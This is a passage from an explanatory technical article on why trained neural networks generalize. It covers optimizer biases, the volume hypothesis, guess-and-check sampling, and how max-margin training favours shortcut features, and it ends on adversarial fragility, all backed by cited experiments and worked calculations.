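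A two-layer linear network suggests why the ranking changes. When the data contain several independent patterns of different strengths and training starts from small weights, gradient descent learns the patterns one after another, taking time proportional to 1/s for a pattern of strength s. An idealized Muon learns them all at the same speed, so at time t its learned strength for each pattern is the smaller of t² and s. For patterns of strength 9 and 1, Muon has learned both equally at t = 1, when it finishes the weaker one, and it finishes the stronger one at t = 3. Gradient descent has, for a period, learned only the stronger pattern. Learning the stronger pattern first helps if that pattern is the intended one, as when the digit is the stronger pattern and a faint pixel is the shortcut, but hurts if the stronger pattern is the shortcut.

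Learning patterns one at a time can also favour a shared rule over memorization. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used seven ways to encode the numbers 1 to 4 and seven output channels, all connected through one shared layer. The correct output depended only on the number. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of encoding and channel. Models trained with SGD and idealized Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD model gave the right outputs for the other 35. Its shared layer had an effective rank of 4, the rank of the underlying task, while the Muon model's shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

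The result was less stable in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Dragutinović and colleagues trained it to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on steps of −2. SGD found a solution that also worked for the new step size, but Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. SGD also failed when they added layer normalization, added feedforward layers, or switched from squared error to cross-entropy, and each of these changes is standard in language models.

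## Is the preference due to gradient descent, or are most perfect fits alike?

Trained networks may do well on new data because most of their perfect fits do. The volume hypothesis holds that, among weight settings with low training loss, those that generalize fill far more of the space than those that don't, so almost any search would find one. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had asserted the opposite, that the vast majority of perfect fits overfit badly. In experiments small enough to test the hypothesis directly, gradient descent usually generalizes better than random search, by a margin that tends to shrink as the training set grows.

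### Two sources of preference

Many weight settings can give the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. For example, a network with a single ReLU unit, a·max(0, wx), outputs zero for every positive input when w is negative. If the network receives only positive inputs, half of all weight settings therefore give the zero function.

Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that P(f) is much larger for simple functions, meaning those with a short description. Training data S rule out the functions that do not fit but leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Suppose one draws random weights until a draw fits the data, a procedure called guess and check.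 The probability of ending with a fitting function f is then

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is also the Bayesian posterior, hence the B. Gradient descent from a random start ends at f with a probability of its own, P_SGD(f | S).

The architecture may make simple functions common among random weights, and gradient descent may add a further preference, so that P_SGD differs from P_B. Either claim could be true without the other.

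In linear regression, guess and check and gradient descent can produce exactly the same distribution of solutions. This happens when both draw their initial weights from the same Gaussian, with equal variance in every direction. Guess and check keeps only the draws whose component in the span of the training inputs is X⁺y, the minimum-norm solution, and the perpendicular component remains random. Gradient descent moves the first component to X⁺y and never changes the perpendicular one. It adds a preference only if it starts from smaller weights than those guess and check draws.

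In the example with an intended feature of 1 and a shortcut of 3, random weights with variance 1 give perfect fits of the form (0.1, 0.3) + z(3, −1)/√10, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. When the shortcut's sign is flipped, the output is −0.8 + 1.9z. About 34 percent of random fits therefore get the flipped example right, whereas gradient descent from zero always gets it wrong. On average, the shortcut still contributes 90 percent of a random fit's prediction on the original example.

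### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared the two probabilities for real networks. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones in 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated this a million times, stopping each run after the first pass with no training errors. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. To estimate P_B, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which matches a random network in the limit of infinite width.

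The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the random samples. The two methods produced 913 functions in common, which made up 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random samples. A few dozen functions accounted for 90 percent of the probability under either method. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network on film reviews. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of the preference and that the optimizer has a second-order effect.

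A second-order effect can still matter to a user. When Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with Adam and the cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. The agreement between training and random sampling also depended on clean labels. After they randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the error was 5.8 percent for random sampling and 13.4 percent for the trained networks. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the random draws but only 24.3 percent of the training runs, so training had often reached fits that random sampling would hardly ever return. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the label noise, which brings the probabilities of different fits closer together and so leaves more room for other influences.

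The Gaussian process weakens this comparison because it describes infinitely wide networks. Very wide networks can be close to the kernel regime, where they behave like linear models, and in linear models the two procedures can coincide anyway. The match is therefore weaker evidence about networks that learn their features.

### Guess and check with real networks

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided this approximation by actually running guess and check. They repeatedly drew all the weights of LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, uniformly between −1 and 1 until it classified every training image correctly. The tasks were two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 2 to 32 training images. Random labels for 32 images would all be correct about once in four billion tries, so the experiment could not be much larger. The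 result was not inevitable, because the same network could also fit the training images and get all 10,000 test images wrong.

Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check did about as well as SGD when they compared networks with similar training loss after normalizing the weights. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better if they didn't match the losses, because most random fits have a higher loss.

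In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the agreement between SGD and guess and check to SGD's starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 give large outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then nearly vanish, and SGD stops improving the margin. Guess and check is unaffected because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its predicted classes. Peleg and Hein fitted 2,000 LeNets to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check averaged 82.8 percent accuracy on test images. SGD averaged 83.6 percent when its starting weights came from the same distribution, and 96.3 percent when they came from a standard, smaller initialization. Widening the network improved SGD and left guess and check mostly unchanged. Adding layers hurt both, which they attribute to the architecture.

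For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time, and again found accuracy similar to SGD's. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang, Emam and colleagues trained a larger image network with 11 gradient methods and two others, all of which generalized far better than a linear model. These results suggest that finding fits that generalize well does not require gradients. But as Chiang and colleagues note, a search that improves its weights step by step can also have an implicit bias, so these results do not measure volume.

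### What theory proves about random fits

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that the answer can depend on the network's shape. The paper studies matrix factorization, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from some weighted sums of its entries.

As the factors get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data, because a product of very wide random matrices approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The known sums then carry no information about combinations of entries perpendicular to them, just as the data in linear regression leave the perpendicular weights random. With Gaussian weights, the benefit of seeing the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k for width k. Gradient descent from a small start does recover the matrix in a two-layer linear case, under conditions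 on the measurements, so it has a preference there that random sampling lacks. The theorem assumes a fixed tolerance for fitting the data, so it does not rule out that guess and check would do better with a stricter tolerance at each width.

Depth has the opposite effect. In a product of many random matrices, one singular value comes to dominate. If each layer halved the second singular value relative to the first, ten layers would reduce it to about a thousandth, leaving a matrix of nearly rank 1. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the target has rank 1 and the product is normalized, the probability that guess and check fails to generalize falls like 1/d with depth d. In this case random weights already favour matrices close to rank 1, as the target requires, and the proof does not extend to targets of higher rank. In small experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements,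 guess and check got worse with width and better with depth.

Enough data can also make random exact fits agree. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, assume that the network can reproduce the true function exactly and that the labels contain no errors. Each example removes at least one dimension from the set of wrong fits. Once that set has fewer dimensions than the set of correct weight settings, a random exact fit is correct with probability 1. If the network has d weights and the correct settings form a set of dimension c, d − c + 1 examples are enough.

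This threshold is less informative for deep linear networks than for nonlinear networks with smooth activations, because in the linear case it is never below the number of examples that would determine a linear function anyway. For a nonlinear example, suppose the true function is a network with ten inputs and two hidden units, and the trained network has 100 hidden units. The threshold is 124 examples, although the trained network has 1,201 weights. But a fit counts as correct if it is correct on the kind of inputs that appear in training, so a fit that relies on a shortcut also counts if the shortcut matches the label on all of those inputs.

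### Volume as the training set grows

The term "volume hypothesis" can refer to a claim about which fits training finds or a claim about which fits generalize. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the first version, in which volume is the main influence, apart from the loss, on where gradient descent ends. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, showed that one version can be true when the other is false.

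In one study, researchers trained networks on subsets of MNIST of different sizes. They then moved each solution's weights in 500 random directions to measure the surrounding region where the loss on a small subset stayed below 0.1. Solutions from 60 images had larger regions than solutions from all 60,000, but their test accuracy was 67.5 percent, compared with 97.7 percent. The better solutions also fitted the 60 images, but training on those images never found them. In this case, volume seems to explain why training selected the worse solutions.

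More data shrinks the regions that fit. For a fully connected network on MNIST, tenfold more data cut the largest radius by about a third. With 1,000 weights, shrinking that much in every direction would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁸³. Regions that were once relatively small can then become the largest ones left. Fan and colleagues found exceptions on a spiral-shaped dataset and on modular arithmetic, where training sometimes reached smaller regions than the alternatives. They suggest that there may be enough of these smaller regions to make their total volume large, but their method does not measure total volume.

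In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a technique from physics to estimate total volumes in networks of up to a million weights. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally did better on new data than those SGD reached, especially when the networks were narrow. This conflicts with Peleg and Hein's results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) proposed that the results differ because the studies used different amounts of data, and they tested amounts in between.

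The experiment used image classifiers whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. The networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights and learned ten classes from 30, 300 or 600 images. Counting the settings directly is impossible, so the method takes a random walk through them, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate g of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and accepts a flip with probability min(1, g(old)/g(new)). Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which pushes the walk towards rarer combinations. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, g is proportional to the true count. The longest run took 645 hours.

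The table gives test errors in percent for the smallest network. The random column shows the most common error among perfect fits, and the other column shows the error from full-batch gradient training with Adam.

| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Gradient training | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 71.5 | 41.3 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 33.4 | 16.8 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
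| MNIST | 600 | 25.0 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 68.3 | 41.2 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 37.9 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 32.7 | 23.6 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that optimization matters most when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as data accumulate. The gap in percentage points between the errors of random fits and trained networks does shrink with more data, but some shrinkage is inevitable as both errors fall. On MNIST, the ratio of the errors grew, and at 600 images a typical random fit still made more than twice as many mistakes as a trained network. Most of the narrowing came between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, the gap between random fits and mini-batch training widened slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. Six hundred images are only 1 percent of MNIST, and networks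 with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones, so extrapolating to a language model would be rash.

### If volume does the work

To the extent that a fit's volume in parameter space determines how likely training is to find it, the choice of optimizer matters little, and the result depends on the architecture and the data. The differences between SGD and Adam on data with shortcuts suggest that volume is not the only factor. Changing the architecture can shift a function's probability among random fits and its probability under training together. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling to a convolutional network, its best function became more common both among random fits and among networks trained with Adam, and the trained networks' error fell from 2.25 to 1.96 percent.

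Even if volume explains the preference, that doesn't make training more likely to select the intended solution. Pakman and colleagues note that whether a fit generalizes depends on the task, so good generalization can't be a property of volume itself. They regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the bias towards simple functions. A shortcut can be simpler than the intended solution. Nearly all of these experiments also tested networks on data from the same source as the training data, so a network that had learned a shortcut would still have scored well.

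Suppose that random weights give the shortcut rule 1,000 times as often as the intended rule, and both fit the data. Guess and check then returns the shortcut 1,000 times as often, no matter how many more examples that fit both rules are added. If each exception to the shortcut that must be memorized makes a fit ten times rarer, three exceptions make the two rules equally likely, and six favour the intended rule by 1,000 to 1. When a grader's errors follow a pattern, they are exceptions to the intended rule, so each one moves the odds towards the exploit.

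## Does gradient descent prefer a shortcut when every label is correct?

Gradient descent can prefer a shortcut even when every label is correct and the intended feature alone would fit all the data. A linear classifier trained on separable data moves towards the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Relying on a large shortcut feature and memorizing a few exceptions can require a shorter vector than relying on the intended feature. More exceptions weaken this preference. In deep networks, the result also depends on which features the network learns first.

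### The price of an exception

Suppose a linear classifier has an intended feature of size 1, which always matches the label, and a shortcut of size B = 10. The shortcut matches the label on all but k examples, where it points the wrong way. Each of these k examples has a detail of size s = 10 that is unique to that example, which the classifier can use to memorize the example.

As before, multiply every input by its label. Let u be the weight on the intended feature, v the weight on the shortcut and p the weight on each private detail. The max-margin solution minimizes

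u² + v² + kp²

subject to

u + Bv ≥ 1 on ordinary examples and u − Bv + sp ≥ 1 on exceptions.

At the solution both constraints hold with equality. Let t = Bv be the part of an ordinary example's score that comes from the shortcut, so that u = 1 − t. On an exception, the intended feature contributes 1 − t and the shortcut contributes −t. The private detail has to supply the missing 2t, which takes a weight of p = 2t/s. The squared length of the weight vector is then

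(1 − t)² + t²/B² + 4kt²/s²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

t = 1 / (1 + 1/B² + 4k/s²).

A new example with the shortcut flipped has no private detail that the classifier has memorized, so its score is (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t.

| Exceptions k | Shortcut's share t | Score of a new example with the shortcut flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.65 |
| 25 | 0.50 | +0.005 |
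| 100 | 0.20 | +0.60 |

The two pure strategies explain these numbers. Using only the intended feature gives a squared length of 1. Using only the shortcut gives 0.01, plus 0.04 for each exception that has to be memorized. The two squared lengths are equal at just under 25 exceptions, which is also where the classifier starts to get flipped examples right. Memorizing an exception adds so little here because the private details are large. If they had size 2, each exception would add 1, and a single exception would reduce the shortcut's share to a half.

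So training does not always favour the fit with the least to memorize. In this example the intended rule requires no memorization, but with five exceptions to the shortcut, the classifier still takes most of its score from the shortcut and memorizes all five. Training favours the fit with the smallest total weight length, and using a large feature can save more length than memorizing the exceptions adds.

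The formula does not depend on the number of ordinary examples, so adding a million more photos of cows on grass would not change the max-margin solution. Adding photos with a fixed rate of exceptions would change it, because the number of exceptions would grow. At one exception in a hundred, 500 photos contain 5 exceptions and 10,000 contain 100. On this calculation, more data of the same kind would eventually fix the problem. It may help less with real data, because fitting more examples with the intended feature can also require larger weights.

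### When the intended feature is noisy

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained image networks of increasing width on CelebA, where gender is a shortcut for hair colour and blond men are the rare exceptions. The loss gave each combination of hair colour and gender the same total weight, so the few blond men counted as much as the many blond women. The smallest network couldn't fit all the training photos, and its test error on the worst group was 25.6 percent. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error got more than 60 percent of the worst group wrong, although their average test error was lower.

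Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, showed the same pattern. A model with 90 random features had a worst-group test error of 26.6 percent, while models with enough features to fit every training photo had an error of at least 42.4 percent.

These comparisons depend on the reweighted loss. Without it, worst-group error was high at every size, so small networks relied on the shortcut too. Reweighting corrected this in small networks but not in large ones, as the max-margin theorem predicts. Multiplying an example's exponential loss by a constant c has the same effect as lowering its score by log c, which becomes negligible as the scores grow. A network too small to separate the classes always makes some training errors, so the example weights continue to matter.

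To find out what drives the effect, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples with 100 noisy core features and 100 much less noisy shortcut features. The shortcut agreed with the label on 90 percent of the examples. At these noise levels, even the best rule based on the core features gets about 16 percent of the examples wrong, so a model using it would have to memorize about 480 examples. A model using the shortcut has to memorize only the 300 exceptions. The largest models had a worst-group error of about 55 percent, against 28.5 percent for the best small model. When half the examples were exceptions, a model using the shortcut would have had to memorize 1,500, and the large models did better on the worst group than any small one. Large models were also no longer worse when the researchers replaced the shortcut features with pure noise.

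They then proved a version of this for a linear model with one core feature, one shortcut and many noise features that serve as private details. If the model fits the classes with the shortcut, the squared length of its weight vector grows with the number of exceptions. If it uses only the core feature, noise makes that feature misleading on a constant fraction of the examples, so the squared length grows with the size of the dataset. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. The theorem requires an extreme imbalance, with at least 100 exceptions making up no more than one example in 2,001, so the dataset must have over 200,000 examples. The simulations show the effect even when one example in ten is an exception.

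In these models, the core features leave some labels uncertain and the shortcut supplies information they lack, so a sceptic could argue that using it is justified. That argument doesn't apply to many real tasks, where the core features are enough to determine the label. For example, a cow can be identified by its shape on any background.

### When the intended feature is perfect

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why training would use a shortcut in easy tasks, where the intended features completely determine the label and the shortcut has only two values, chosen independently of everything except the label. The simplest such dataset has four points, one for each combination of an intended feature of ±1 and a shortcut of ±B.

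On these four points, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. Its weights must satisfy both u + Bv ≥ 1 and u − Bv ≥ 1, and the shortest solution is u = 1 and v = 0. This holds even if the shortcut agrees with the label 99.9 percent of the time. In the earlier formula, the private details have size zero, so memorizing is impossible and a single exception makes t zero. But classifiers trained on real images do use shortcuts, so the four points must leave something out.

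Nagarajan and colleagues found two missing factors. They call the first geometric skew. In image data, the shortest weight vector that separates the classes gets longer as the number of examples grows. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they take the growth as an observation and do not explain it. Let ‖w_all‖ be the length needed to separate all the examples with the intended features, and ‖w_min‖ the length needed to separate just the exceptions. The exceptions are few, so ‖w_min‖ is much smaller. The classifier can therefore save length by using the shortcut for the majority and a short vector such as w_min for the rest. For a shortcut of size 1, its weight w_sp in the max-margin solution satisfies

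1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1, where r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖.

If r = 0.01, the shortcut contributes at least 0.8 to an ordinary example's score. Flipping it lowers the score by at least 1.6, so any example that had a score of 1 gets the wrong sign. If r = 0.9, the shortcut contributes at most 0.11. Above r = 0.25, the lower bound on the shortcut's contribution is negative and gives no information.

The theorem covers linear classifiers, but the same pattern appeared in a deep network. When the researchers gave CIFAR-10 images a line whose colour correlated with the class, a ResNet (a standard deep image network) lost at least about 10 points of accuracy once the correlation disappeared. In another test, most training photos of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by 20 points or more when every test photo had the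 green tint. The researchers traced this drop to a correlation that a person looking at the photos might not notice, between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

The other factor, statistical skew, comes from stopping training after a finite time. On the four points, it shows up even though the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. Suppose B = 1, the shortcut agrees with the label on a fraction p of the examples, and gradient flow on the average exponential loss starts from zero. The scores at time t are then exactly

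log(1 + 2pt) on ordinary examples and log(1 + 2(1 − p)t) on exceptions.

The intended feature's weight is half the sum of these scores, and the shortcut's weight is half their difference. As training continues, the shortcut's weight approaches ½ log(p/(1 − p)). Training never removes it, but the intended feature's weight outgrows it logarithmically. For p = 0.9, the shortcut's weight is 17 percent of the intended feature's at time 1,000 and 8 percent at time 1,000,000. For p = 0.99, the figures are 43 and 19 percent. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of the same form, shrinking like 1/log t and growing with p, for all their easy tasks without geometric skew.

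To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each training image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the distances between examples, so it can't create a geometric skew. The networks trained on the duplicated data still did worse when the researchers changed the size of the shortcut and its correlation with the label. This is good evidence that frequency matters by itself, at least over the training times used in practice.

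Adding noise to the inputs restores the private details that the four points lack. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses inputs with 300 coordinates: one equals the label, one is a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label 90 percent of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples for up to 50,000 passes classified all of them correctly, with a training loss around 10⁻⁹. On test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time, its accuracy was below 40 percent, worse than guessing. A classifier with a positive weight on the coordinate that equals the label, and zero weight on the others, would have scored 100 percent.

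Puli and colleagues explain this result with a theorem about the max-margin classifier. Let n be the number of examples, k the number of exceptions and d the number of input coordinates. If n is large enough, there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k)

together imply, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), that the shortcut contributes more to the score than the intended feature does. The classifier then gets at most half of new exceptions right. The proof builds a competitor that memorizes by adding up the noise vectors of all the exceptions. This raises the score of each exception in proportion to d, while the random disturbance to the other examples grows only like √d. The condition allows d to be smaller than n, so the classifier can come to depend on a shortcut even with fewer weights than examples.

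The experiment supports this theorem less strongly than it appears to. With 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates, the theorem allows at most about 37/C₁ exceptions. The run had about 100, and nobody has specified C₁. The earlier formula is also a reason for caution. For a noise vector with 298 coordinates, and so a squared length of about 298, it gives the shortcut a share of 0.43, just under half. The formula assumes that private details do not overlap, but 1,000 noise vectors in 298 dimensions must overlap, which makes memorizing harder and should lower the share further.

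Unfinished training is therefore probably a large part of the explanation. At the first step, the average push on the shortcut's weight is (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = 8, and the push on the intended weight is 1. Since the shortcut is also ten times as large, it then contributes 80 times as much to an ordinary example's score. Further training reduces this imbalance only logarithmically. The cause makes little difference to someone using the classifier, because 50,000 passes is already more training than most models get.

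### Simple features crowd out complex ones

A feature's size and the number of exceptions to it determine how much a linear model relies on it. A deep network can also compute features of different complexity, and it tends to use the simple ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands along the feature.

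In one image dataset, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photo. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy, and all four used the digit alone. Swapping the photos at random between pictures left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, but swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks reached 95.4 percent accuracy when it had only the photos, so the photos were not too hard to learn from.

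The result was just as one-sided on artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. A network that combined all the features could have had a much wider margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, than the trained networks had. The theorems about deep networks do not rule this out, because they guarantee only a KKT point and measure the margin relative to the length of the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Shah and colleagues proved that training on a simple feature and a three-band feature gives the simple one a weight larger by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms, where d is the input dimension. The three-band feature's weights hardly move from their random starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss and covers only a small number of steps, so it describes which feature dominates early in training and does not cover the limit of infinite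 training.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a complex one is more accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted 95 percent of the labels, while each of the complex, seven-band features predicted all of them. The networks reached between 98.4 and 99.9 percent accuracy on the training data, but only about 94 to 95 percent on test data. Randomizing the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. They had learned the simple rule and memorized most of the examples on which it failed. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100 percent on test data. The seven-band features are artificial and unusually hard for their size, so the result may be less clear with ordinary photos.

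Choosing the training settings with the best accuracy on held-out data does not always prevent this. Shah and colleagues chose their settings this way from a grid of step sizes, batch sizes, momentum values and weight decays, and the networks still ignored the better features. For linear regression, Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty strength with the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature, and where a stronger penalty would increase that reliance.

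Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, the intended feature was 90 percent accurate, but a network with several layers could still prefer an 85 percent accurate shortcut if the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. This preference grew with the number of layers. An 18-layer ResNet trained on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours indicated the class, also relied too heavily on the larger shape, including when the smaller one predicted the class better.

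Linear models showed little of this bias because the data differed from those in the earlier calculation. Both of Hermann and colleagues' features were noisy, and the inputs contained no other information a model could use to memorize the errors. A linear classifier therefore could not separate the classes, and only one solution minimized the loss. Changing the size of a feature just rescales its weight in that solution. A large shortcut has an advantage when several solutions fit the data equally well, and a nonlinear network has many more ways to fit the same data.

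### The intended feature is often still inside the network

A network that classifies by the shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Retraining the last layer showed this in the Dominoes experiment. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied how this happens, using strings of +1s and −1s as inputs. The intended feature was a function of one set of positions, such as the product of ten of them, and the shortcut was a simpler function of another set. They measured what the network used for its predictions. They also retrained the last layer to extract each feature, which measured what the network could have used.

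The hidden units divided into one group that responded to the positions making up the shortcut and another that gradually came to respond to those of the intended feature. Simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations delayed the second group. The delay was small up to a certain strength of correlation and then rose sharply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99 percent of the time, the network eventually fitted the intended function perfectly. The shortcut units remained, however, and their last-layer weights stayed stable. Qiu and colleagues argue that retraining the last layer works mainly by reducing those weights.

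Their networks received new examples at every step, so they could not memorize them, and each exception to the shortcut kept pushing them towards the intended feature. With a fixed training set, a network can memorize the exceptions, which then produce almost no gradient. This may be why the networks of Shah and colleagues never learned the complex features, and why Qiu and colleagues found that learning the intended feature more slowly led to worse results on limited data. If the shortcut has no exceptions, nothing pushes the network further once it has learned the shortcut.

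LaBonte and Muthukumar proved part of this account in 2026. In their setup, the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is +1 if their signs differ and −1 if they agree. Neither input predicts the label by itself. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label on all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining d − 3 inputs are noise. A two-layer ReLU network starts with small random weights and trains by SGD on new batches. They analyze how the weights change in two phases.

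1. At first the network's outputs are close to zero, so every example has about the same influence. The shortcut correlates with the label directly, and its weight in each hidden unit gets an immediate push. For the XOR inputs the pushes nearly cancel, which leaves a head start smaller by a factor of about √d. Both kinds of weight then grow exponentially, with the shortcut far ahead. By the end of this phase the network follows the shortcut on almost every example.

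2. The ordinary examples now have large scores, so their gradients are tiny. These examples make up nearly all the data, and without their gradients the weights for XOR hardly grow. The shortcut's weight continues to rise, but more slowly.

If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, then after about as many steps as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100 percent on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions. No example appears twice in training, so the preference for the shortcut comes entirely from the order in which the network learns, not from memorization.

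The condition on λ means that exceptions almost disappear as the inputs get longer. When λ stays fixed, there is so far only a simplified analysis, together with simulations. The exceptions eventually pull the shortcut's weight back down, and some of the hidden units then learn XOR while others keep the shortcut. For a single idealized unit that starts with an XOR weight of w₀, the XOR weight catches up after a time of about

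log(√g/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), where g = log((1 − λ)/λ).

With w₀ = 0.01, this is 13 units of time (steps multiplied by step size) if one example in ten is an exception, 59 if one in a hundred is, and 404 if one in a thousand is. If training stops between 59 and 404 units, whether the network has learned the intended rule depends on how rare the exceptions were.

### Right on the data and easily fooled nearby

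A classifier can get every training example and nearly every test example right and still change its answer after a tiny, well-chosen change to the input. This fragility is linked to shortcuts. Shah and colleagues looked for one small change that would mislead a network on many of the pictures that combine a digit and a photo, and 99.3 percent of that change fell on the digit's pixels. But fragility can also arise without a shortcut that fails on some of the data. Theorists have proved that in certain settings it follows from the implicit bias itself.

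Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider training inputs of length √d that are almost perpendicular to each other. A robust two-layer ReLU network for such data has one hidden unit for each example, with a negative bias term so that the unit outputs zero on all the others. Changing this network's answer on a training example requires moving the input by a constant fraction of √d. Gradient flow instead leads to a KKT point, by the margin theorem for homogeneous networks. The paper proves that, if each class has a fair share of the m training examples, then at every KKT point, moving any one of them by about √(d/m) is enough to reverse the network's answer.

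A linear classifier shows why. Suppose that d = 10,000 and that there are 2,500 perpendicular inputs, each of length 100. The weight vector Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ/d gives each example a score equal to its label, 1 or −1. This vector has length 0.5, so a change of length 2 along it can bring any example to the decision boundary, whereas the robust network withstands any change of length up to about 25. The linear classifier is fragile because it is sensitive to the directions of all 2,500 examples, so small movements along each of them add up to a large change in the score. Trained ReLU networks have the same weakness, even though they could have responded to each example separately.

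The harmful change is the same for every example, apart from its sign. It is a multiple of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which depends on the training data and not on the network's width or starting weights, so anyone with the data could compute its direction without access to the network. The theorem has a serious restriction, which is that the number of examples, or at least the number with the lowest score, must be smaller than the number of input dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of change also fooled networks trained on much larger datasets.

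*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the restriction for clustered data. Each cluster has a single label, and the cluster centres are almost perpendicular. If the training set contains somewhat more examples than there are clusters, then with high probability every KKT point classifies new examples accurately, however wide the network is, so the implicit bias prevents harmful overfitting in this setting. But when the K clusters are balanced between the classes, a change of length about √(d/K) reverses the network's classification of almost all new examples. Here too, there is an equally accurate network that withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

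So held-out accuracy does not distinguish the robust network from the fragile one, and making the network wider does not help, but changing the architecture can. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study the same kind of data but raise each ReLU unit's output to a power p, then divide by a power of the unit's weight length to keep the scale the same. Each unit then responds less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. They argue that ordinary ReLU units learn the average direction of a whole class, whereas units with p of 3 or more learn the centres of individual clusters. If there are K clusters and their centres have length 1, a classifier built from class averages fails under changes of length about 1/√K (0.1 for 100 clusters), while one built from cluster centres withstands changes of up to about 0.71.

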